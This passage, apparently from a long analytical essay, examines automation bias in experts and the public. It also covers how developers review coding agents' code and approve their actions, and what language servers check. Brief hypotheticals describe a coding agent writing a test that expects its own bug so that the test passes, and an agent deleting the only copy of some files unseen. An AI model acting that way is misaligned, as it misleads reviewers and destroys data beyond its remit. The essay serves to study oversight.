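Checking each sequence would not have helped, because they all followed the rule. To find the mistake, a user has to look for a case that would prove the guess wrong, for instance by asking whether 2, 8, 14 also follows the rule.

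### Pathologists and physicians

Most of the people in these experiments had little knowledge of the subject and little to lose. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts did a task from their own field, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from an AI that analyses images. They worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

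The estimate matters because some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI's estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone moved to the right side after seeing the AI's estimate. Experts rarely had to accept the AI's figure outright to cross the threshold. On average they moved about halfway towards it, so someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% might settle on 30%.

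The experts' estimates were still more accurate on average with the AI. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

The 7% could understate or overstate automation bias. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong alone. The share would be higher among only the cases where wrong advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one. But experts don't always give the same estimate for the same image, and nobody in the study repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

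Time pressure did not make these mistakes more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points against 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's figure when short of time. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

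A trial with physicians is closer to how people use chatbots. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for the trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional reference works or both. The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for a random half of the physicians.

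NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given ChatGPT recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of participants in each group had consulted ChatGPT.

All of these physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but it did not prevent all errors. The course may have helped, but the trial can't show this because everyone had taken it. The trial also can't show whether physicians would have done better without a chatbot, because both groups had one.

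### Rejecting right answers

A correct answer doesn't help a user who rejects it. Research on advice from other people has mostly found that people rely on it too little. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, concluded that people are also more likely to reject correct advice from an AI than to follow wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. When the recommendation came from an AI and the picture was fairly easy, the results were:

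| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row probably includes many people who did not reject the advice. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it. People who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch when they received correct advice, so they seem to have been counted as rejecting it.

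The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures and got AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 519 trials in total. The table is based on 516, so it appears to include nearly every trial with AI advice, whether or not the advice differed from the cadet's first answer. If about half of the advice was correct, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. That is hard to believe of people who got 77% of the practice pictures right by themselves, so many of them must have simply agreed with the advice.

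The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did is more solid, and it held after adjusting for practice scores. The researchers suggest military training may be the reason. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had three more years to get used to AI and its mistakes.

Two other experiments give a cleaner comparison, because they separate people who accepted advice from those who turned it down. The figures for Jones and colleagues come from their fourth experiment, in which either GPT-5 or another participant argued against a person's answer:

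| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles where people consulted the AI | 93% | 80% |
| Jones and colleagues, AI adviser | 78% | 63% |
| Jones and colleagues, human adviser | 65% | 33% |

People over-relied on the AI much more often than they under-relied on it, but did both about equally often with a human adviser. The human advisers may have been easier to resist because their messages were only a quarter as long as the AI's and they often had to argue about subjects they did not understand.

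People can also miss a right answer by never asking for it. On puzzles where the AI in Shaw and Nave's experiment had the right answer, people still got 29% wrong. They consulted the AI on only 54% of these puzzles, though they nearly always followed it when they did. Some who didn't consult it may have distrusted it, but others were probably just sure of their own wrong answer.

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when they know the task. Among the studies that found this bias in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, the few that tested experts on realistic tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of it. Two others found the bias in people who had relevant knowledge, such as medical students, but were doing an unfamiliar task, such as labelling articles by topic. Knowing the subject may not be enough without practice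 at the task itself. However, the survey covers few studies, and its subgroups add up to ten instead of nine. The physicians in Pakistan were also doing something close to their ordinary work, and wrong advice still hurt their performance considerably.

### Checking an answer that cites sources

Experts can check an answer against what they already know, but other people have to look it up, and a citation at least gives them a place to start. The experiments above provide little evidence of how often people look answers up. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked things up. Only the experiment with physicians included reference works.

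To check a citation, a reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage, and judge whether it supports the claim. Suppose a chatbot says that time pressure makes pathologists accept wrong AI advice more often, and cites *Stuck on Suggestions*. The paper exists, and its abstract discusses automation bias and time pressure, so a reader who only opens the link may accept the claim. But the relevant passage reports 19 such mistakes with a countdown and 19 without one, so the claim is wrong.

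A reader can find the cited passage and still miss the chatbot's mistake. Suppose the chatbot says that physicians diagnose less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and cites scores of 73.3% and 84.9% from the trial from Pakistan. The reader can find both scores in the paper, but to spot the mistake, they have to notice that both groups had ChatGPT and that only the planted errors differed.

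A reader can check whether a source exists and whether it contains a particular number or quotation. Deciding whether it supports the claim usually takes judgement and more time. A source that supports the claim may still be wrong. For example, someone who checks the claim that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials will find that figure in the paper, and would have to work through the number of trials to start doubting it.

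An answer with eight citations takes 24 minutes to check at three minutes each. If one citation is bad, checking two at random gives a 25% chance of finding it. It makes more sense to start with the claim that would change what you do if it were false.

Some evidence suggests that people take little interest in where answers come from. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* cites studies in which people who used a chatbot to look up a topic did not ask it to elaborate on its sources. This is weak evidence about whether they checked the answers, since someone can open a link without asking the chatbot anything.

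People might also trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they never open them. The experiments above can't show whether this happens, because none compared the same answers with and without citations. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting wrong answers, and citations could plausibly have the same effect.

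Even a reader who checks every citation can be misled by what the answer leaves out. If you ask a chatbot for evidence that a supplement works, it might cite five real studies that found a benefit and omit ten that found none. Each citation would pass all three steps. As in the number game, you would have to look for evidence against the claim, such as a review that covers all fifteen studies.

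## Reviewing the work of coding agents

A pull request can mislead a reviewer by what it leaves out. The reviewer sees a diff, which shows the lines that changed. Code that depends on those lines may be in files the diff doesn't include.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove the company's test accounts from its customer lists. The agent adds a condition to the shared function `get_customers`, adjusts the pages that use it and writes some tests. The pull request changes 240 lines in nine files, and every line does what it appears to do. But each night another program gets the test accounts from `get_customers` and logs in with them to check that customers can still pay. The function no longer returns those accounts, so the program now tests nothing and reports no failures.

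A reviewer could read all 240 lines carefully and miss this. To find it, they would have to ask what else uses the function and whether any of those uses need the test accounts.

The reviewer also has to work out why the agent made the change this way. It could have filtered the accounts out on each page, which would not have affected the nightly program. If a colleague had written the change, the reviewer could ask why they chose the shared function, and the colleague might then remember the nightly program. The person who prompted the agent may not know there was a choice. The reviewer can ask the agent, but then has to check its explanation too.

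### Ten changes a day, then twenty

Suppose a reviewer gets ten changes a day and spends 30 minutes on each, for a total of five hours. If the team starts using agents and opens twenty changes a day, reviewing them at the same pace would take ten hours. If the reviewer still has only five hours, they can spend an average of 15 minutes on each change.

Suppose also that one change in five has a serious fault, and that a 30-minute review finds 60% of these faults and a 15-minute review finds 40%. If the team reviews ten changes a day for 30 minutes each, it misses 0.8 faults a day on average. If it reviews twenty for 15 minutes each, it misses 2.4, three times as many for twice the output.

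Reviewing ten changes properly and merging the other ten unread would be slightly worse than skimming all twenty, at 2.8 faults a day. So skimming everything can be sensible if all the changes carry the same risk. If they don't, the reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of the five that affect payments and 10 minutes on each of the other fifteen, which also takes five hours.

The reviewer could also insist on 30 minutes for every change and let the rest wait. The queue would grow by ten changes a day, so after five working days a new change would wait five days for review. Pull requests would take much longer to merge, even though the reviewer would spend no more time reading than before.

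A team has more time for reviewing if agents do more of the writing, but the reviewers may not be the people whose time is saved. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions*, from a research programme on software delivery, describes developers who use AI to produce a very large change quickly and reviewers who must still check every line by hand.

### What reviewers say they do

The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers about their work with coding agents in August and September 2026. Fifty-five percent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code.

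Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The time needed to replace rejected code grows with the size of the change. A programmer can replace a bad line in seconds but might need a day to replace nine files.

Eighty-three percent of these developers said agents reduced their workload, though 63% rated at least half of the ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the sample reported both.

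These are opinions, and nobody timed the reviews. The researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. This filtering may have removed some honest answers and missed some from bots.

A second survey, published in October 2026, asked whether people review AI-written changes differently. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, put matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests to 239 practitioners. Respondents reported using about the same number of methods to check difficult logic, 3.03 on average for human code and 2.90 for AI code. They differed more in which methods they used and what satisfied them:

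| What reviewers reported | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

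So reviewers use tests more on AI code but are less willing to approve the code because of them. That may look inconsistent, but it makes sense if the agent wrote the tests too. An agent that wrote the faulty `last_n` function might also write this test for it:

```python
assert last_n([10, 20], 0) == [10, 20]
```

If a coding agent writes a test that expects the buggy behavior, the test passes, and it will fail when someone fixes the bug. Reviewers have a good chance of noticing this if they read the test, but not if they only see that all tests passed.

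The respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For AI-authored changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, while understanding the purpose from the description moved down from 2.98 to 4.01 and writing feedback also moved down. These rankings don't measure total review time, since someone who spent twice as long on every activity would give the same ranking. The study therefore suggests that people divide their review time differently for AI-authored changes, but it doesn't show whether those changes take longer to review.

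Reviewers may also be less strict in practice than they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The experiment covered single revisions, where questions such as who will maintain the code hardly arise. In the survey, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing an AI-authored change, and 14.6% gave it for a human-authored change.

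### A theory built from 3,100 opinions

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) uses what practitioners write in public to try to explain why reviewers might pay less attention to agents' code, which neither survey does. The researchers collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026, and used a language model to label the claims in them. They then built a theory, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

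The most important links here lead to what they call review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change. Having more code to review leads people to skim, and it also tires them, which makes them less willing to review well. Polished code also lowers review depth because it looks safe. When nobody knows the reasons behind the code, even an attentive reviewer is slower and less effective, because they have no stated intention to compare the code with.

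The theory includes a vicious circle in which reviewers who skim this month's changes understand less of the code they have to review next month, because they learn a codebase by reading changes closely. It also includes an opposing effect, in which people who are suspicious of AI code read it more carefully. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents can make review better or worse depending on how a team organises it.

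The theory is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some of the sources come from companies that sell review tools, and some may have been written by a model. Bloggers also read each other, so their many posts saying that polish makes reviewers less careful are not independent observations. The claim that more code leads to skimming is easy to believe, because reviewers have less time for each line unless they get more time overall. The claim that polish leads to skimming is less certain. The experiment with commented code is consistent with it, but all the code in that experiment was correct.

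The surveys and the documents behind the theory rely on people's accounts of their own work. These accounts may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster.

### Approving an agent's actions

A reviewer of finished code sees only part of what an agent did. Suppose the agent runs out of disk space while working on the customer list and deletes the only copy of some old exports. The diff would not show the deletion. Many agents therefore ask for permission before they run a command, read a sensitive file or connect to the internet.

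Someone approving a coding agent's action has to predict its effect in the middle of other work and may not be able to undo it, whereas someone reviewing code can come back to the diff later.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully are apparently not much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

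The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who often approved even one of the survey's seven types of action without studying it. For individual types, the share of all respondents who often did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. It is also reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command without studying it.

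Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

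Usage data doesn't rely on people's own reports of how careful they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click without reading. Like an acceptance rate, it can't show this alone, because a perfect checker would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe.

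Through a research vendor, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97%, though the testers had no projects of their own to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention. But if people who click quickly get through more requests, they would also make up more of those who saw the late commands, which could explain part of the fall.

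Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The human testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so asking them as well would have stopped few additional commands. But the comparison leaves out how many safe commands the automatic check blocked, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

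By February 2026, many users had stopped approving actions one at a time. The news site The Decoder reported Anthropic's figures from that month, which showed that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%.

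Experienced users may be supervising in a different way. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of 448 developers at Microsoft, distinguishes between an AI whose work takes effect only after a developer signs off and one that goes ahead unless the developer stops it. Turning on automatic approval moves a developer from the first arrangement to the second. Because they can no longer refuse a request, they have to interrupt instead, so we would expect them to interrupt somewhat more often even if they were no more watchful. Whether this is safe depends on whether they notice a bad action before it finishes, and some actions, such as deleting a folder, may take less than a second.

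### Records from GitHub

GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, records who reviewed each pull request and what they decided. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during seven months of 2025.

Reviewers approved agents' code in 30.1% of the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% of the later half. When the reviews were sorted into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. Comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the extra time was mostly spent waiting in a queue, and that reviewers were getting used to agents' code and inspecting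 it less.

The records don't rule out the possibility that the agents' code improved. Yu and colleagues accept this but consider the drop in comments a sign that reviewers were making less effort. It is a weak sign, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. They also point out that approvals of human-authored changes in the same projects fell over the same period. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything, but it is also consistent with only the agents having improved.

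Their best evidence against this is that approval was more closely correlated with a reviewer's experience than with the date. But experience could also improve the code, because some reviewers are checking changes they asked an agent to make, and after 50 attempts they may have learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed GitHub records and found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-authored pull requests that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human-authored ones, about 14%. Both this finding and that of Yu and colleagues could be right, although Agarwal and colleagues see them as contradictory. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers did. Most of the period Agarwal and colleagues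 studied also came after the period covered by Yu and colleagues. Reviewers may now be checking more changes, but less thoroughly.

For 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-authored ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Either choice is defensible, since the developer did not write the code but may share any misunderstanding in the prompt.

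Tracking changes after they are merged would give better evidence of whether review works. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code changes from five agents with changes from people, including how often projects later reworked or undid them. On several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from each other than from people, so an average for "AI code" may not describe any of them well.

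A low revert rate wouldn't prove that an agent's code was good. People may give agents easier tasks, and a team can revert a change only after noticing a problem. The change to `get_customers` might go unnoticed for months, and the team would then probably fix it with a new change, which wouldn't count as a revert.

### Telemetry from companies

GitHub's public records mostly cover open-source projects. For companies, the largest source is telemetry, meaning data that development tools record automatically. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of it from 22,000 developers. Faros sells software for measuring engineering work. For each team, it compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most:

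| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents (failures in live systems) per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros doesn't give the starting values, so an increase of 441.5% could take a review from 20 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes, or from two days to nearly eleven. The table also doesn't show how long anyone spent reading, because time in review includes time the pull request spends waiting for someone, as in the growing queue in the earlier example.

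These telemetry figures do not necessarily confirm the Harness survey, in which most people said that code review now took more of developers' time, because a developer could wait three days for a colleague's approval without either of them doing any extra work. Harness and the company behind the telemetry also both sell products to organisations worried about such delays.

The figures mostly describe people who used AI to write code and then submitted it themselves, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own. There was also no comparison group, so other changes at these companies over the two years, such as layoffs or new ways of recording bugs, could have contributed to the results.

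Pull requests had 28.7% more bugs but were 51.3% larger, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. This is a rough calculation, because the two averages may not cover the same teams. Faros says it plans to examine whether the increase in bugs and incidents remains after adjusting for size.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is harder to interpret because it doesn't match other figures Faros reports. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests. If the number of developers stayed about the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%. A few teams with very large increases could have pulled up the average, or Faros may have calculated the figures from different sets of teams. In either case, the 242.7% figure doesn't establish that a typical change is now more than three times as likely to cause an incident.

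Comparing the 441% rise in median review time with the 91% rise Faros found in 2025 needs care, because the full report says that the two datasets covered different groups of companies and can't support a precise year-on-year trend. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* nevertheless puts the two figures side by side and labels the result "Bottleneck deepening".

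## What a language server guarantees and what it leaves to be checked

The reviewer of the `get_customers` change needed to find out what else used that function. If the nightly program is in the same project, a language server can include it in a list of places that use the function, and the reviewer can open each one to check. The server can't determine whether the nightly program needs the test accounts, because that depends on what the program is for.

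### From source code to an answer

Suppose a project contains a file called `customers.py`, shown here without the body of its function:

```python
from datetime import date

class Customer:
    email: str
    signed_up: date
    last_order: date

def get_customers() -> list[Customer]:
    ...
```

Another file, `report.py`, uses it:

```python
from customers import get_customers

for customer in get_customers():
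    print(customer.signed_up)
```

A language server first parses these files, turning the text into a tree that records what each part is. The tree records `get_customers()` as a function call, but the same word in a comment as part of the comment.

The server then builds a table of names. The entry for `get_customers` records that it is a function defined on line 8 of `customers.py`. The server can match the call in `report.py` to this entry by following the import. It also works out types. Since `get_customers` returns a list of `Customer` objects, the variable `customer` in the loop must be a `Customer`.

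The server can now answer an editor's requests mostly by looking things up:

| Request | What the server does |
|---|---|
| Definition | Finds the entry for the name under the cursor and returns its location |
| References | Returns every place that it has matched to that entry |
| Completions | Works out the type of `customer` and lists what can follow the dot, including `email`, `signed_up` and `last_order` |
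| Errors | Reports names that don't exist, such as `customer.signedup`, and values of the wrong type |
| Rename | Finds the references and returns a text edit for each one |

*Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (Schena, Mustafin and Kotovich, 2026) describes a server for the programming language Eiffel. The server reads the project's configuration file, finds the libraries the project uses, analyses those too, and indexes every class. It avoids running a full compiler, partly for speed and partly so that it still works when files are missing or contain errors, as they often do while someone is typing. A server built this way may therefore miss some errors that the compiler would report.

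### One request and its reply

Editors and servers exchange requests in a standard format called the Language Server Protocol. Connecting ten editors to twenty languages could take as many as 200 separate integrations without a standard, but the protocol reduces that to 30 because each editor and each language's server has to support it only once. Schena and colleagues counted 302 servers and 65 clients (editors and similar tools) on the protocol's official website.

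Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* goes through a typical session. The editor notifies the server when the programmer opens a file and again when the programmer changes it, so the server works from the text on the screen and not the last saved version. The server sends back errors and warnings without waiting for a request. If the programmer puts the cursor on a name in `use.cpp` and chooses "Go to Definition", the editor sends a message like this, slightly shortened here:

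```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "method": "textDocument/definition",
  "params": {
    "textDocument": { "uri": "file:///project/use.cpp" },
    "position": { "line": 3, "character": 12 }
  }
}
```

The server replies:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "uri": "file:///project/provide.cpp",
    "range": {
      "start": { "line": 0, "character": 4 },
      "end": { "line": 0, "character": 11 }
    }
  }
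}
```

Counting starts at zero, so the cursor was on the fourth line of `use.cpp`, and the definition is a seven-character name on the first line of `provide.cpp`. The reply contains only a file and a position. Microsoft credits this simplicity for much of the protocol's success, since editors for every language already work with files and positions. It also lets the programmer check the reply by opening the file at that position.

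### What the user no longer has to check

If `signed_up` appears in the completion list after `customer.`, the programmer doesn't need to check that it exists, because the server found it in the code. The server also gives the same answer whenever it analyses the same code in the same way, so a colleague who runs the same lookup should get the same location. A language model, by contrast, may write a different function each time it gets the same prompt.

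Programmers make use of this reliability. *An empirical investigation of code completion usage by professional software developers* (Mărășoiu, Church and Blackwell, 2015) found that professionals often used completion to debug their own code, taking a missing suggestion as a sign that they had made a mistake. For example, if `signed_up` is missing from the list, `customer` may not be a `Customer`. A model's suggestions are less useful for this, since the model might suggest `signed_up` anyway.

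The programmer still has to choose among the valid suggestions. Aye (2020) points out in *Sequence Model Design for Code Completion in the Modern IDE* that the rules of a language can produce all the valid suggestions but don't indicate which are likely. A programmer who wants to list the customers who signed up in the last 30 days could pick `last_order` by mistake. Because that field exists and is a date, the server reports no error, but the program will list recent buyers instead.

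The table compares what a person has to check in two kinds of language-server output and two kinds of model output:

| | Language-server completion | Language-server rename | Model's one-line suggestion | Model's whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Nothing | Nothing | Whether each name in the line exists | Whether each name in the function exists |
| Types | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Whether the values have the right types | The same, including what the function takes and returns |
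| Behaviour | Whether the chosen method does what its name suggests | Whether anything relies on the old name when the program runs | Whether the line gives the right result | Whether the function gives the right result for every input |
| Intent | Whether this is the option the programmer needs | Whether the new name is a good one | Whether the programmer wanted this step | Whether the function solves the right problem |
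| Completeness | What else the line needs | Comments, strings and files the server did not analyse | Whether other lines have to change too | Missing cases, and changes needed elsewhere |

The first two rows make the model look worse than it is in practice. Once the model's code is in the editor, the language server analyses it too, and the editor underlines an invented method as it would a typo. Some tools use a language server to filter a model's suggestions before anyone sees them. The other three rows are harder to check automatically. For instance, a language server reports no error in the faulty `last_n` function.

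The server guarantees less in a language such as Python, where programmers can leave out types. If `get_customers` did not declare its return type and its body read rows from a database, the server might not be able to determine the type of `customer`. It would have little to list after the dot and might not flag a misspelt name.

### How long it takes to choose

Programmers used this kind of completion for years before language models could write code. Robbes and Lanza cite a 2006 study in which all 41 Java developers used it. In a survey reported in *Practitioners’ Expectations on Code Completion* (2023), 72% of practitioners said they often used completion. The survey also found that 96% used the tools built into their editors and about 13% used plug-ins such as Copilot, though the plug-in figure is surely out of date.

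In *When Code Completion Fails*, Hellendoorn, Proksch and colleagues measured how long developers take to choose a completion. They analysed 15,245 completions that 66 developers applied in Visual Studio, which fills its lists using similar rules. The median time was 0.93 seconds and the mean was 2.1 seconds. Ninety percent took less than 3.76 seconds, but the slowest 10% accounted for more than half of the total time.

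Completing a local variable took about one second on average, a method call 2.6 seconds and a field (a value stored in an object, such as `signed_up`) 3.1 seconds. For more than half of the method calls, the developer had not typed any of the name when the completion list opened, compared with 6% for local variables. Hellendoorn and colleagues think developers are often unsure which method they are looking for. If so, they spend most of the time on slow completions deciding between valid options, a choice the tool leaves to them.

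Long lists probably make this harder. *The Hidden Cost of Code Completion* (Jin and Servant, 2018), which uses the same recordings, reports that the median list had four items, but about 16% of lists had 250, the maximum. When developers chose an item from a 250-item list, it was typically around 15th. They took longer to choose from longer lists and more often chose nothing. But the lists open automatically, so many of the developers who chose nothing may have been typing a name they already knew and ignoring the list.

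In the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues, programmers spent about four seconds on average checking a suggestion before accepting it. That is less than twice the 2.1 seconds for an ordinary completion, even though a Copilot suggestion can supply a whole line or more and a completion supplies one name. If we count only the time before acceptance, a language server has little advantage over Copilot.

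If the language server has an advantage, it should come after the developer accepts a completion, the stage when Copilot's users went back to check some of the suggestions they had accepted. The Visual Studio recordings can't show how much checking completions need at that stage, because the measured time stops when the developer applies the completion. If a developer picked `last_order` in one second and then spent an hour finding the mistake, it would still count as a fast completion.

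### Copilot against IntelliSense

No study seems to have timed the same people checking both kinds of output. The closest is an early experiment, *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), which timed whole tasks. Twenty-four people, nearly all students, did one Python task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, the standard completion tool in VS Code. The three possible tasks, each limited to 20 minutes, were editing a data file, collecting links from a web page and drawing a chart.

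People who finished took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. Five failed to finish with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. Neither difference was statistically significant. The average times make Copilot look somewhat faster than it was because they leave out people who did not finish.

In three of the five failures with Copilot, the participant got stuck trying to fix incorrect code. They had noticed the error but underestimated how long it would take to fix. The two failures with IntelliSense came from inexperience with the charting library. This fits the comparison table, since IntelliSense did not supply enough code to keep anyone on a wrong approach for 20 minutes, but it also left people to work out how to draw the chart.

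Participants could search the web with either tool, so the experiment partly compares Copilot's code with code people found online, which also needs checking. Vaithilingam and colleagues suggest that online code usually has fewer bugs and comes with explanations and other people's comments. Nineteen of the 24 participants still preferred Copilot, although only ten said they felt more confident about its code than about IntelliSense's suggestions.

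Researchers have measured how quickly people choose a completion and, in a different group, how long people spend checking Copilot's suggestions. We infer from how language servers work that a completion needs less checking after the programmer accepts it. The inference is strong for existence and types, which the server has already checked. For a rename across a hundred files, its strength depends on how often the tool gets the rename wrong.

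### When references are missing

A list of references helps a reviewer only if it is complete. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared coding agents that used a language server with agents that used text search, which finds every place where the same characters appear. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to a function in requests, a small Python library. It did this three times for each of five functions:

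| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Language server | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of the places the agent listed that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct places that the agent listed. About a quarter of the text search results were wrong because they came from comments, strings or unrelated functions with the same name, while none of the language server's results were wrong.

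The perfect score of 1.00 is partly a result of the test's design, because the same language server, pyright, provided both the agent's tool and the answers used for grading. An agent that repeated only what pyright gave it could not be marked wrong. If text search had found a real call that pyright missed, the test would have marked it as a mistake. Text search can return matches in comments and strings that aren't calls, so the language server probably was more precise, but the score doesn't show that pyright makes no mistakes.

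Xu thinks recall was equal because the agents were not thorough enough to find the remaining third with any tool. Alternatively, the answer key may have counted lines that import a function as well as lines that call it, so an agent that correctly listed only the calls would lose marks whichever tool it used. Both kinds of agent got a perfect score on the one function used in a single file, where there would be no import lines to leave out.

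How much the language server helped depended on the function's name. In hono, a TypeScript project, text search had a precision of only 0.07 for `parseAccept`, and the language server helped a great deal. For `decodeBase64`, text search returned no false matches and the language server made no difference. A reviewer looking for uses of a function with a distinctive name may do just as well with text search.

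Xu also found that a language server can return an incomplete list without any warning. For the function `to_native_string`, pyright at first returned only the definition, even after a 40-second wait. It returned 14 references after every source file in the project was opened, which took about 15 seconds. Another server for the same language, pylsp, returned only five. The same code therefore gives the same answer only with the same server and after it has finished indexing.

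A missing reference is harder to notice than a wrong one. A programmer who opens an entry unrelated to the function will see that it doesn't belong, but nothing on the screen looks wrong if the list leaves out the nightly program. A programmer who takes the list as complete and changes the function has made an omission error. It isn't clear how often this happens to people, because the experiment ran the server from a script, and some tools wait for indexing before they display results.

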